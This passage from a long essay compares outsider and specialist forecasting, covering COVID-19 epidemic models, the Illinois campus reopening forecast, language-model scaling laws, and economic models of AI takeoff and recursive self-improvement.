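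Specialists also made large errors. In a mid-March 2020 survey of 18 infectious-disease modelers, described by Recchia and colleagues, the combined 80% range for reported American cases on 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual number was 139,061. The modelers' range for American deaths in 2020, 195,000 to 1.2 million, did contain the outcome of about 380,000. Schlegelmilch, Redlener and Hansen (2020), who worked on disaster preparedness at Columbia, predicted on 7 July in *America Is on Track for a Million Coronavirus Cases a Day* that there would be at least 800,000 deaths by the end of the year. That was about twice the actual number, an error in the opposite direction from Levitt's.

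### RAMP

In late March 2020 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked modelers from other fields to help the country's epidemic modelers. The physicist Michael Cates led the scheme, Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP), and more than 1,800 people volunteered. RAMP did not produce a series of forecasts that could be scored like the Hub's, so its overall value is hard to judge. Specialists also had to explain the problem to newcomers when they had very little time to spare.

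RAMP's most convincing work improved or checked what specialists had already built. Graeme Ackland, a physicist at Edinburgh, and his colleagues reran the Imperial College model that had influenced Britain's decision to lock down. In October 2020 they reported that the model would have forecast the first wave well with an R0 of about 3.5. Imperial's main scenario had used 2.4, which made the simulated epidemic double about every five days when the real one was doubling about every three.

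## 1976 to 2022: people who respond to the process and to the forecast

A better estimate of R0 improves an epidemic forecast only as long as people keep behaving as they did when the estimate was made. Critics of outside modelers complain most often that the models leave out how people react. Von Foerster's equation did not allow for couples choosing to have fewer children, and option traders changed their prices once they had a formula to follow. Economists have probably argued about this problem the most, because they were first embarrassed by it in their own models.

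### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that economists could not use relationships found in past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. He was criticizing the large statistical models that specialists had built and governments relied on.

The standard example concerns inflation. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, is

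$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where π is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. Unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper for firms, so they hire more. For twenty years inflation varies around 2% and everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots the data finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government then aims for 6% inflation in order to get unemployment down to 3%. This works for a year. Once workers and firms expect 6%, they build it into wages, and unemployment goes back to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

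The economist's line fit the data well, and more data from the same twenty years would not have revealed the problem. She needed either a theory of how people form expectations or data from a period with a different policy.

A columnist for The Fiscal Times applied the critique to physicists in finance. A person, unlike a television, ducks when someone threatens to throw a brick at them. Traders likewise change their behavior when they are losing money to someone who has found a pattern in prices. Successful trading firms know this and keep looking for new patterns. The column also claims, without evidence, that physicists' neglect of economics worsened the losses of the financial crisis.

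### Reflexivity

In his 1987 book *The Alchemy of Finance*, the investor George Soros described a broader idea he called reflexivity. Investors try to understand a company, but their beliefs also change it. One of his examples was the conglomerates of the 1960s. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year and has a million shares, which trade at $20. It issues 500,000 new shares to buy another company that also earns $1 million but that investors value at only $10 million. Earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.33, although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for growth and keep paying 20 times earnings, the shares rise to almost $27, which makes the next purchase cheaper. Soros's theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict when such a process will stop.

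People can respond to the process itself, for instance by avoiding restaurants when deaths are rising. They can also respond to a policy, as workers do in the inflation example, or to a published forecast. If a process has risen and fallen before, a modeler can estimate people's response to it from past data. Past data are much less useful for predicting how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried. If people respond to the forecast, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the forecast was good.

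Even so, a public forecast can in principle be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954. Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody were warned, and that announcing a forecast of F deaths reduces the number to 500,000/(1 + F/50,000). If the forecaster announces 500,000, about 45,000 people die. If she announces 135,000, about 135,000 die, as she forecast. But to find that number she has to know how people will react. And if she wants to save lives, she should announce 500,000 even though it will be wrong, because about 90,000 fewer people will die.

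### Why an epidemic can level off

Response to the process is the easiest of these to put into an epidemic model. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let contacts fall as deaths rise. (Joshua Weitz has a doctorate in physics but had worked in biology for many years.) Their model has an extra stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious, but the argument also works in the SIR model. Let δ be the number of deaths per day and $\delta_c$ the number at which people halve their risk of passing on the infection. The number k sets how sharply they react. Then

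$$\frac{di}{dt} = \gamma i\,(R_{\text{eff}} - 1), \qquad R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{R_0\,s}{1 + (\delta/\delta_c)^k}$$

Infections stop growing when $R_{\text{eff}}$, the number of people each case actually infects, is 1. Solving for δ gives

$$\delta^* = \delta_c\,(R_0 s - 1)^{1/k}$$

When daily deaths are below δ\*, people are careless enough for infections to grow, and when deaths are above it, they are careful enough for infections to shrink. Daily deaths therefore move toward δ\*, even when hardly anyone is immune.

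For example, in a population of 10 million with R0 = 3, k = 2, $\delta_c$ of 50 deaths a day and a 1% risk of death from infection, deaths plateau at 50 × √2, or about 71 a day. That means about 7,100 infections a day, so after 100 days about 7% of people have been infected and the plateau has dropped only to 67 deaths a day. If people didn't react and infections lasted six days on average, the SIR model would give a peak of about 5,000 deaths a day.

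Deaths come weeks after infection, so people who respond to deaths react late. Infections overshoot the plateau, then fall below it, and the epidemic comes in waves. In Weitz and colleagues' simulations, the waves were larger when the delay before death was longer.

The economist Andrew Atkeson compares the effect to a car's cruise control, which keeps the speed nearly constant on hilly roads. In *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics* (2021), he reports that the growth rate of deaths stayed fairly close to zero in many countries and American states after the first phase of 2020, as this theory predicts.

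The model's details fit less well. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with phone-based data on people's movements in 17 American states. In the simple model, people are most careful when deaths peak, but in most of the states they had begun to move around more before the peak. Adding fatigue and lasting precautions such as masks made the model reproduce this pattern, but also made it flexible enough to fit a wider range of data. The evidence that $R_{\text{eff}}$ tends to return to about 1 is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why people become more or less careful.

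### The University of Illinois

The best-known outside modelers to misjudge people's behavior in the pandemic worked at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov are physicists who had also studied viral evolution and population dynamics. They began modeling COVID-19 in March 2020 and were soon reporting to the governor's office, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021). Goldenfeld and the civil engineer Ahmed Elbanna led a larger group for the plan to reopen the campus that autumn. The epidemiologist Rebecca Lee Smith helped lead the part of the program that decided whom to test.

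*Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which simulated 46,850 people following real class schedules from 2019 and moving between classrooms, libraries, restaurants, bars and home. In the simulation, an infected person gave off almost 40 times as much virus per hour at a party as in a class, and about 7,000 students went to bars or parties on Thursdays and weekends.

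The plan depended on finding infected people early, so that they could isolate and stop infecting others. The group calculated that testing everyone once a week would cut transmission to 71% of its previous level, and testing every three and a half days would cut it to 45%. With an R0 of about 3, neither schedule alone would bring the reproduction number below 1. In the simulation, twice-weekly tests combined with masks and distancing brought it down to 0.35, and adding contact tracing and a phone app brought it to 0.19. The university had planned to test weekly but switched to twice a week because of the model, according to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald.

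With the strongest measures, the model projected 686 cases by Thanksgiving, including about 200 that students would bring with them (CU-CitizenAccess). Goldenfeld said at a public briefing that the team's message came "not from personal opinion, but from hard data and mathematical predictions". According to the University of Illinois' *COVID-19 briefing*, all the speakers also stressed that the plan depended on people complying.

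The count passed the forecast within about two weeks of the start of classes. It was 1,754 by 8 September and 2,645 by 12 October. Shortly before the Thanksgiving break it was more than 3,800, over five times the forecast, as The Daily Illini's *From tests to protests* (2020) reported.

The group expected entry tests to find about 300 infected students, and the tests found 288. They had also included plenty of parties in the model. But they had assumed that students who knew they were infected would isolate, and some went to parties anyway or hosted them. "What we didn't anticipate was that they would break the law," Goldenfeld told Quanta. Elbanna also blamed slow test results, though he thought they mattered less.

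Brent Roberts, who directed the university's Center for Social and Behavioral Science, had already warned on 16 August that the models needed to include students who would not comply, and that there would be more of them than people cared to admit (The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University’s COVID-19 predictions* (2020)).

Low average compliance does not fully explain the error. The group later estimated that 50 to 70% of people complied, but when they ran the model with 60% compliance, the reproduction number was 0.5. With that reproduction number, 288 imported cases lead to about 576 cases in total. To reach 3,800 without further imports, the reproduction number would have had to average about 0.92. Infections from outside the campus account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the students who ignored isolation also went to the most parties. A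 model that uses average compliance would then underestimate the spread, as would one that uses the average number of sexual partners in May and Anderson's formula.

On 2 September the university told undergraduates to limit themselves to essential activities for two weeks. It also tested students in the worst-affected buildings three times a week and used text messages to isolate infected students faster. The share of positive tests fell from 2.86% on 30 August to 0.25% on 12 September, and new cases dropped from 895 in the worst week to under 150 a week by early October. Ranoa and colleagues say they can't determine how much each change contributed. The peak came three days before the order, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

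Two other researchers at the university, Eric Jakobsson and Santiago Núñez-Corrales, had forecast a peak of 1,300 to 2,800 cases in the first weeks of the semester, depending on the restrictions. They came closer on both the number and the date, but they admitted they had underestimated the benefit of the testing program, so two errors may have partly canceled out.

The program itself did well. Nobody in the campus community died of COVID-19 or went to the hospital with it that semester, and contact tracers found no spread in classrooms. Ranoa and colleagues compared 251 counties with large universities and found that deaths in the surrounding county were less than a quarter of what they expected. (The people who designed the program made this comparison, and it can't separate testing from other differences between counties.)

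Goldenfeld and Smith both said the model was for comparing measures, not for predicting the number of cases. This is a good defense of the advice to test twice a week, which would have been right with 700 cases or 4,000. It does less to justify the university's confidence in reopening, which depended on keeping the reproduction number below 1 with real students.

### What response adds to a long-range forecast

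Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tried to measure how much modeling people's reactions improves forecasts. They collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, up to 20 weeks ahead, made between April 2020 and March 2021 by 61 models on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Two of the researchers independently classified each model from its documentation, and they agreed in 90% of cases. About half of the Hub's modeling groups represented transmission with compartments, as the SIR model does. Another 38% used curve fitting, regression or machine learning, and most of the rest combined several models.

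Errors grew by about 8% with each extra week. Models without transmission did better than ordinary compartment models for the first four or five weeks and worse after that. On average, the best type was a compartment model that reset its number of infected people to match the latest data before each forecast.

This comparison could not isolate the effect of response, because hardly any of the models included it. According to the study's supplement, *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, most compartment models assumed that the latest reproduction number would continue. Two of the best long-range models were exceptions. IHME's later model assumed that states would impose restrictions once daily deaths passed 8 per million people. In Gu's model, the reproduction number settled near 1 some time after a state reopened, as the plateau equation implies.

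Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple compartment model in which transmission falls as people perceive a higher risk of death. They ran it with and without this response, from 46 starting dates in 53 states and territories. The version without the response did worse than most of the Hub's models, while the version with it beat the median of all the models and ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead.

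The result also explains why it was so hard to beat a baseline that predicts no change in deaths. If people's responses keep the reproduction number near 1, deaths change little from week to week, so a forecast of no change will be roughly right even though it uses no epidemiology.

Running the same model twice and changing only one thing gives better evidence than comparing different teams. But the researchers built their model when they already knew that the epidemic had come in waves. American states also had their waves at similar times, so a model that happened to get the autumn of 2020 right would look good in almost every state. The 46,116 comparisons therefore provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. The study stops before vaccines and the Delta variant had much effect, and it scores only central forecasts, not ranges.

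### Specialists who held behavior fixed

Professional epidemiologists also often left out how people respond. In March 2020 the Imperial College team projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behavior. In 2014 modelers at the CDC projected that, without further action, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by January 2015. Fewer than 12,000 people died in the whole West African epidemic.

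The usual reply is that these were scenarios, not forecasts, and the Imperial team had called its scenario unlikely. The Australian epidemiologist James McCaw told Quanta Magazine that such scenarios frightened people into preventing them, and that this doesn't make the model wrong. He is right that a scenario can't fail just because its conditions never arose, but that doesn't cover every case. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* points out that even models that included official containment measures, but not people's own precautions, projected far more Ebola infections than occurred.

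Scenarios that leave out people's responses also exaggerate what policies achieve. If a modeler compares a lockdown with a world in which nobody reacts, the lockdown's estimated effect includes the effect of precautions that people would have taken anyway. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to compare visits to American businesses on either side of borders between places with different rules. Visits fell by 60% in spring 2020, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Weitz and colleagues note that an influential analysis of European lockdowns did not allow for voluntary precautions.

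The public also has trouble telling scenarios from forecasts. An Austrian group of modelers therefore decided to publish only short-term forecasts, as it explains in *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system*.

### Economists as outside modelers

Most economists who took up epidemic modeling in 2020 knew that people change their behavior in response to an epidemic. Tomas Philipson had argued in work on HIV in the 1990s that people take more precautions as a disease becomes more common and fewer as it recedes. But many of these economists made mistakes that an epidemiologist would have caught.

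In March 2020 Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt published a model in which people work and shop less to avoid infection. They assumed that, without this response, 60% of the population would eventually catch the virus, a figure they took from a speech by Angela Merkel. Figures like hers usually refer to the share infected when an epidemic starts to shrink. With an R0 of 2.5, an epidemic starts to shrink once 60% have been infected, but it eventually infects 89%. A final total of 60% implies an R0 of only about 1.5, well below most estimates at the time. They also assumed that two thirds of transmission had nothing to do with work or shopping, so people in their model could do little to protect themselves. Working and shopping less lowered the share infected at the peak only from about 7% to about 5%. According to Atkeson, the share infected at any one time in the United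 States probably never exceeded 2%.

In May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Philipson then chaired, published a chart of American Covid-19 deaths with a cubic curve that fell almost to zero by the middle of the month. Well over 1,000 people a day were still dying of the disease at that point. The council said the curve only summarized the data.

Atkeson made better use of both fields. His first paper on the pandemic used a standard epidemic model in which people did not respond to the disease. By 2021 he could compare results with and without that response. Without it, his model of the United States peaked at more than 30,000 deaths a day and the epidemic was over by the autumn of 2020. When people did respond, daily deaths stayed in four digits, as they did in reality, but the epidemic lasted for years. The response reduced total deaths much less, from 1.5 million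 to 1.27 million, because the virus keeps returning when people relax, until enough of them are immune. Without a vaccine, the model also produced 1.27 million deaths when measures halved transmission for two years.

The model in *A Parsimonious Behavioral SEIR Model of the 2020 COVID Epidemic* fit past deaths well, but to reproduce the winter surge, Atkeson had to assume that people suddenly became less responsive late in 2020. Nobody could have known the date or size of that change in advance.

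His forecast with vaccines was too optimistic. In March 2021 he calculated that if vaccines protected half the population by July, the epidemic would end in late summer or fall with 672,000 total deaths. Vaccination proceeded at close to that pace, but more than 800,000 Americans had died by the end of the year and a million by May 2022. In his model, vaccinated people could not fall ill or infect others, but the Delta and Omicron variants spread among them.

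## 2020 to 2026: how quantitative models of AI takeoff work

Atkeson could compare his epidemic model with a year of recorded deaths, but nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so nobody can check a model of one this way. Modelers can only measure some of the inputs, such as how fast software becomes more efficient, and calculate what would follow if their equations are right.

Almost everyone who builds these models is an outsider to at least one of the fields the models draw on. David Roodman had a mathematics degree and years of experience in development economics, but had not worked in machine learning. Tom Davidson studied physics and philosophy, and was new to both growth economics and machine learning. The AI 2027 team included a former OpenAI employee and experienced forecasters, but no growth economist. Economists wrote or co-wrote many of the 2026 models, and most of these economists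 are outsiders only to machine learning.

### Scaling laws and their correction

Physicists had already influenced how AI companies spend their money. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how language models improve as they grow. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins, led the work at OpenAI with Sam McCandlish, who also had a physics doctorate. Their measure was the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The loss fell as a power law over more than six orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, cut it by about 5%, and efficiently using ten times as much computing power cut it by about 11%.

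Many details of a network's design hardly mattered, as physicists often hope. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss.

They also calculated how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. The best model size grew as the 0.73 power of the budget and the amount of text as the 0.27 power, so a company with a hundred times the budget should make its model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much text. Companies followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

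The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the loss with

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Minimizing L for a fixed budget makes the best N grow as the q/(p + q) power of the budget, and since p and q are nearly equal, this power is about one half. A hundred times the budget should therefore buy a model ten times as large and ten times as much text.

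DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks while using about the same amount of computing power. This was an out-of-sample test, because DeepMind chose the model's size from the formula before training it.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the physicists had gone wrong mainly by using one learning-rate schedule for all models. The learning rate sets how much a model changes at each step. It usually rises during a warmup period and then decays. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing the 2020 result and correcting one thing at a time:

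| Training setup | Power of the budget that sets the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each training run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues' own experiments gave an exponent of 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73 to allow for batch size, the amount of text a model processes at each step. The last layer accounted for about 10% of the computation in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out distorted the trend. The warmup was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it. Matching the decay to each run changed little, so the specialists' explanation of the outsiders' error was mostly wrong. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling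 Laws* (2024) uses Chinchilla's formula to simulate small models, leaves out the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out, and gets roughly their exponent.

Kaplan and colleagues tried various learning-rate schedules and found that the choice made little difference once a model had finished learning. But their main advice was to stop training long before that point, so this finding didn't show whether the choice mattered under the conditions they recommended.

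Later work kept the power law and brought back part of their original formula. The benefit of more text depends on the size of the model in the 2020 formula but not in Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) restores this dependence by raising the sum of Chinchilla's two terms to an adjustable power. This cut the average error for the largest training runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own models, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's data.

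Scaling laws predict the loss, but a takeoff model must also predict how much a better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. The modelers took that part from growth economics.

### From world output to automated research

In 2020 Roodman, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the equation, growth tends to speed up as output rises, as in the 1960 population equation, but random shocks can speed it up or set it back. Most of the historical figures fell near the middle of the range the model predicted. The fitted equation implied that output would almost inevitably become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not believe in infinite output and took the result as a sign that the world economy might be less stable than it looks. His model doesn't explain why income per person in the richest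 countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century.

Davidson offered an explanation in a 2021 report for the same foundation. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do research, the loop could start again, because a richer world could add researchers by building more computers, without waiting for people to be born. Davidson defined explosive growth as at least 30% a year, which doubles world output in under three years, and gave it at least a 10% chance of happening by 2100. Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report by several economists, so specialists could object in public.

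Davidson's 2023 report added computing power and gradual automation. In its model, AI automates more tasks as the effective compute of the largest training run grows, and the automated workers speed up further work on chips and software. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that it has grown about tenfold a year, because each year chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold and software becomes three times as efficient.

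Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could automate 20% of mental work, weighted by its economic value, and AI that could automate all of it. His best guess was that the second requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this takes four years, but spending can grow faster and AI speeds up the later stages. Davidson's median was about three years, with a one-in-four chance of less than a year. These estimates depend heavily on the size of the compute gap, which nobody can measure before AI has crossed it.

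### The condition for accelerating growth

Most of these models contain an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the research effort. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A larger β means that new improvements become harder to find more quickly.

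In Jones's economy, people do the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what changes if AI does all of it. Research effort is then the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting E = CA and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

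With C held fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, or

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This r is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the power 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

The equation has the same form as von Foerster's, with A in place of the population and λ − β in place of 1/k. If r is above 1, efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before:

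| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| 3rd | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| 4th | 14.6 | 3.7 |
| 5th | 19.7 | 3.2 |
| 10th | 87 | 1.4 |
| All ten together | 321 | 32 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take almost 27 years if r is 0.7 and less than three years if r is 1.3. With r at 1.3, the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. But after the first year the two paths differ by less than half a doubling, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart early on, as with the forecasts of world population.

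Ord also points out that growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity at any date. For example, if dA/dt is proportional to A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, but A stays finite. So the singularity comes partly from assuming a power law, which modelers do mainly for convenience. He adds that reaching infinity requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink toward zero. In the example with r = 1.3, the twentieth doubling takes about nine days. If developers need a month to train and test a new system, the formula has stopped applying by then, though the software may already be thousands of times as efficient as at the start.

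Ord also notes that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labor, not in the AI's intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the next few years supported by several forecasting models. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, led the group, which included the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the story, AI that codes better than the best human engineers arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The group considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028.

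For the period after superhuman coding, they estimated how long each further step would take human researchers alone, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people 20 years and AI makes research 100 times as fast, the step takes about ten weeks. Both numbers were largely judgments, because nobody has data on either.

One of their methods for estimating when the superhuman coder would arrive used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. In many of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

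The physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique in June 2025. His main objection was that this curve reaches infinity within a few years regardless of the data on today's AI. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take T + 0.9T + 0.81T + ... = 10T months. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

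The forecast therefore depends little on what AI can do now. Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take a month of working hours requires about 9.4 doublings, or 28 months on this curve. If today's horizon were a million times shorter, AI would need another 20 doublings, but these would delay the date by only about 15 months. With a constant doubling time, they would delay it by seven and a half years. He also complained that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly and that its shape had little justification.

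Lifland replied that month, accepting some of the criticisms and correcting the model, but he defended the idea that doubling times get shorter. The time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that is at least as reliable as people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon without having infinite ability. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the infinity absurd, and it shows that doubling times must shorten at some point if AI is ever to match people at everything. But it doesn't show that they are already shortening, or that each is 10% shorter than the last, and the forecast date depends on those assumptions.

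At the end of 2025, the group released a new model that put full automation of coding roughly three years later than the earlier one had. That delay was longer than the 23 months *AI 2027* had forecast between its own publication and the first superhuman coder. The main reason for the delay was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The group had published its assumptions and code, which let an outsider find problems in the earlier model within about ten weeks. But the revision shows how far the date can move when one uncertain estimate changes.

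### Models with economists as authors

In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published GATE, a model whose authors included an economist. In the model, effective compute grows with spending and research, AI automates more tasks as effective compute grows, and the resulting output pays for more investment. Unlike most models of takeoff, GATE calculates how much people should invest if they foresee these effects. With its standard settings, growth becomes explosive well before AI can do every task, and the best level of AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output, whereas actual spending was in the hundreds of billions. Either investors were missing a very large opportunity or the model leaves out things that worry them. Epoch AI presented GATE as a way to explore assumptions, not as a forecast.

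AI progress could keep accelerating even if software research alone does not pass the threshold. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops separately, giving a probability of about 50% that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These are judgments, but the reasoning draws on work that *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) later developed with full mathematics. Two of Davidson's coauthors, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, are economists.

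Their model has several research sectors that help one another, and an economy whose output pays for more research. To see how this changes the condition, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.8% and the pace of chip progress by 0.4%. A 1% improvement in chips raises the pace of chip progress by 0.6% and of software progress by 0.4%. Neither sector can keep accelerating alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. The strength of the combined loop is the largest eigenvalue of

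$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is about 1.11, so together they accelerate. In a simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This is a conditional claim, since they assume the automation and calculate what follows.

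Epidemiologists use the same kind of calculation to find R0 when groups of people infect one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) draws this parallel explicitly by defining a "reproduction number" for AI, which is the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Several laboratories that learn from one another can exceed 1 together even if none does alone.

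In Burtsev's model, the length of a development cycle limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.3 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes at least 16 months to double, however much research is going on. The reproduction number can fall below 1 again as the remaining improvements become harder. The speed of progress alone therefore can't establish whether AI is driving itself forward.

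### Measuring how close AI is to the threshold

The most direct attempt to check the condition against data comes from a group made up mostly of economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, allow for AI doing only part of the research. They find that progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1$$

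Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort, and their ratio estimates r. The term $\varepsilon_R$ is the proportional gain in research effort from a slightly more capable AI, and $\varepsilon_C$ measures how much more capable AI becomes when software gets more efficient.

They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and estimate $\varepsilon_C$ at 6.5. The condition then requires $\varepsilon_R$ to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

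Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

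That conclusion is fragile. It rests on an average over 16 points, which hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that efficiency grows threefold a year, and one of the estimates they list is tenfold. If efficiency grew that fast and research effort still tripled, the ratio would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. However, effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

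Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that Jones's equation treats research effort as a single number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students can replace the best AI researcher in the world. More efficient software provides more AI workers, but it doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do. Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and shows that both must be above 1.

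The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months, and on the assumption that the lengths of research tasks follow a power law in the tail. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations that drew the inputs at random from their likely ranges. These simulations held computing power fixed and left out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

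Growth in efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. When the simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency grows, progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by about a factor of ten.

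## 2023 to 2026: what AI takeoff models may leave out

Better data on software efficiency would narrow the range of Tadepalli's results but wouldn't reveal a cause missing from the equations. Von Foerster and his students had reasonable population data and still missed the mechanism that mattered most. The possible omissions are easier to list for AI takeoff, because economists, AI researchers and the modelers themselves have been debating them publicly.

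### Tasks that nobody can skip

When a product depends on many tasks, the one done worst, which economists call a weak link, limits the value of the rest. Michael Kremer, who derived the population equation from a count of inventors, published a theory of economic development in 1993 that he named after the O-ring, a rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up in 1986 because that seal failed, although almost everything else on board worked.

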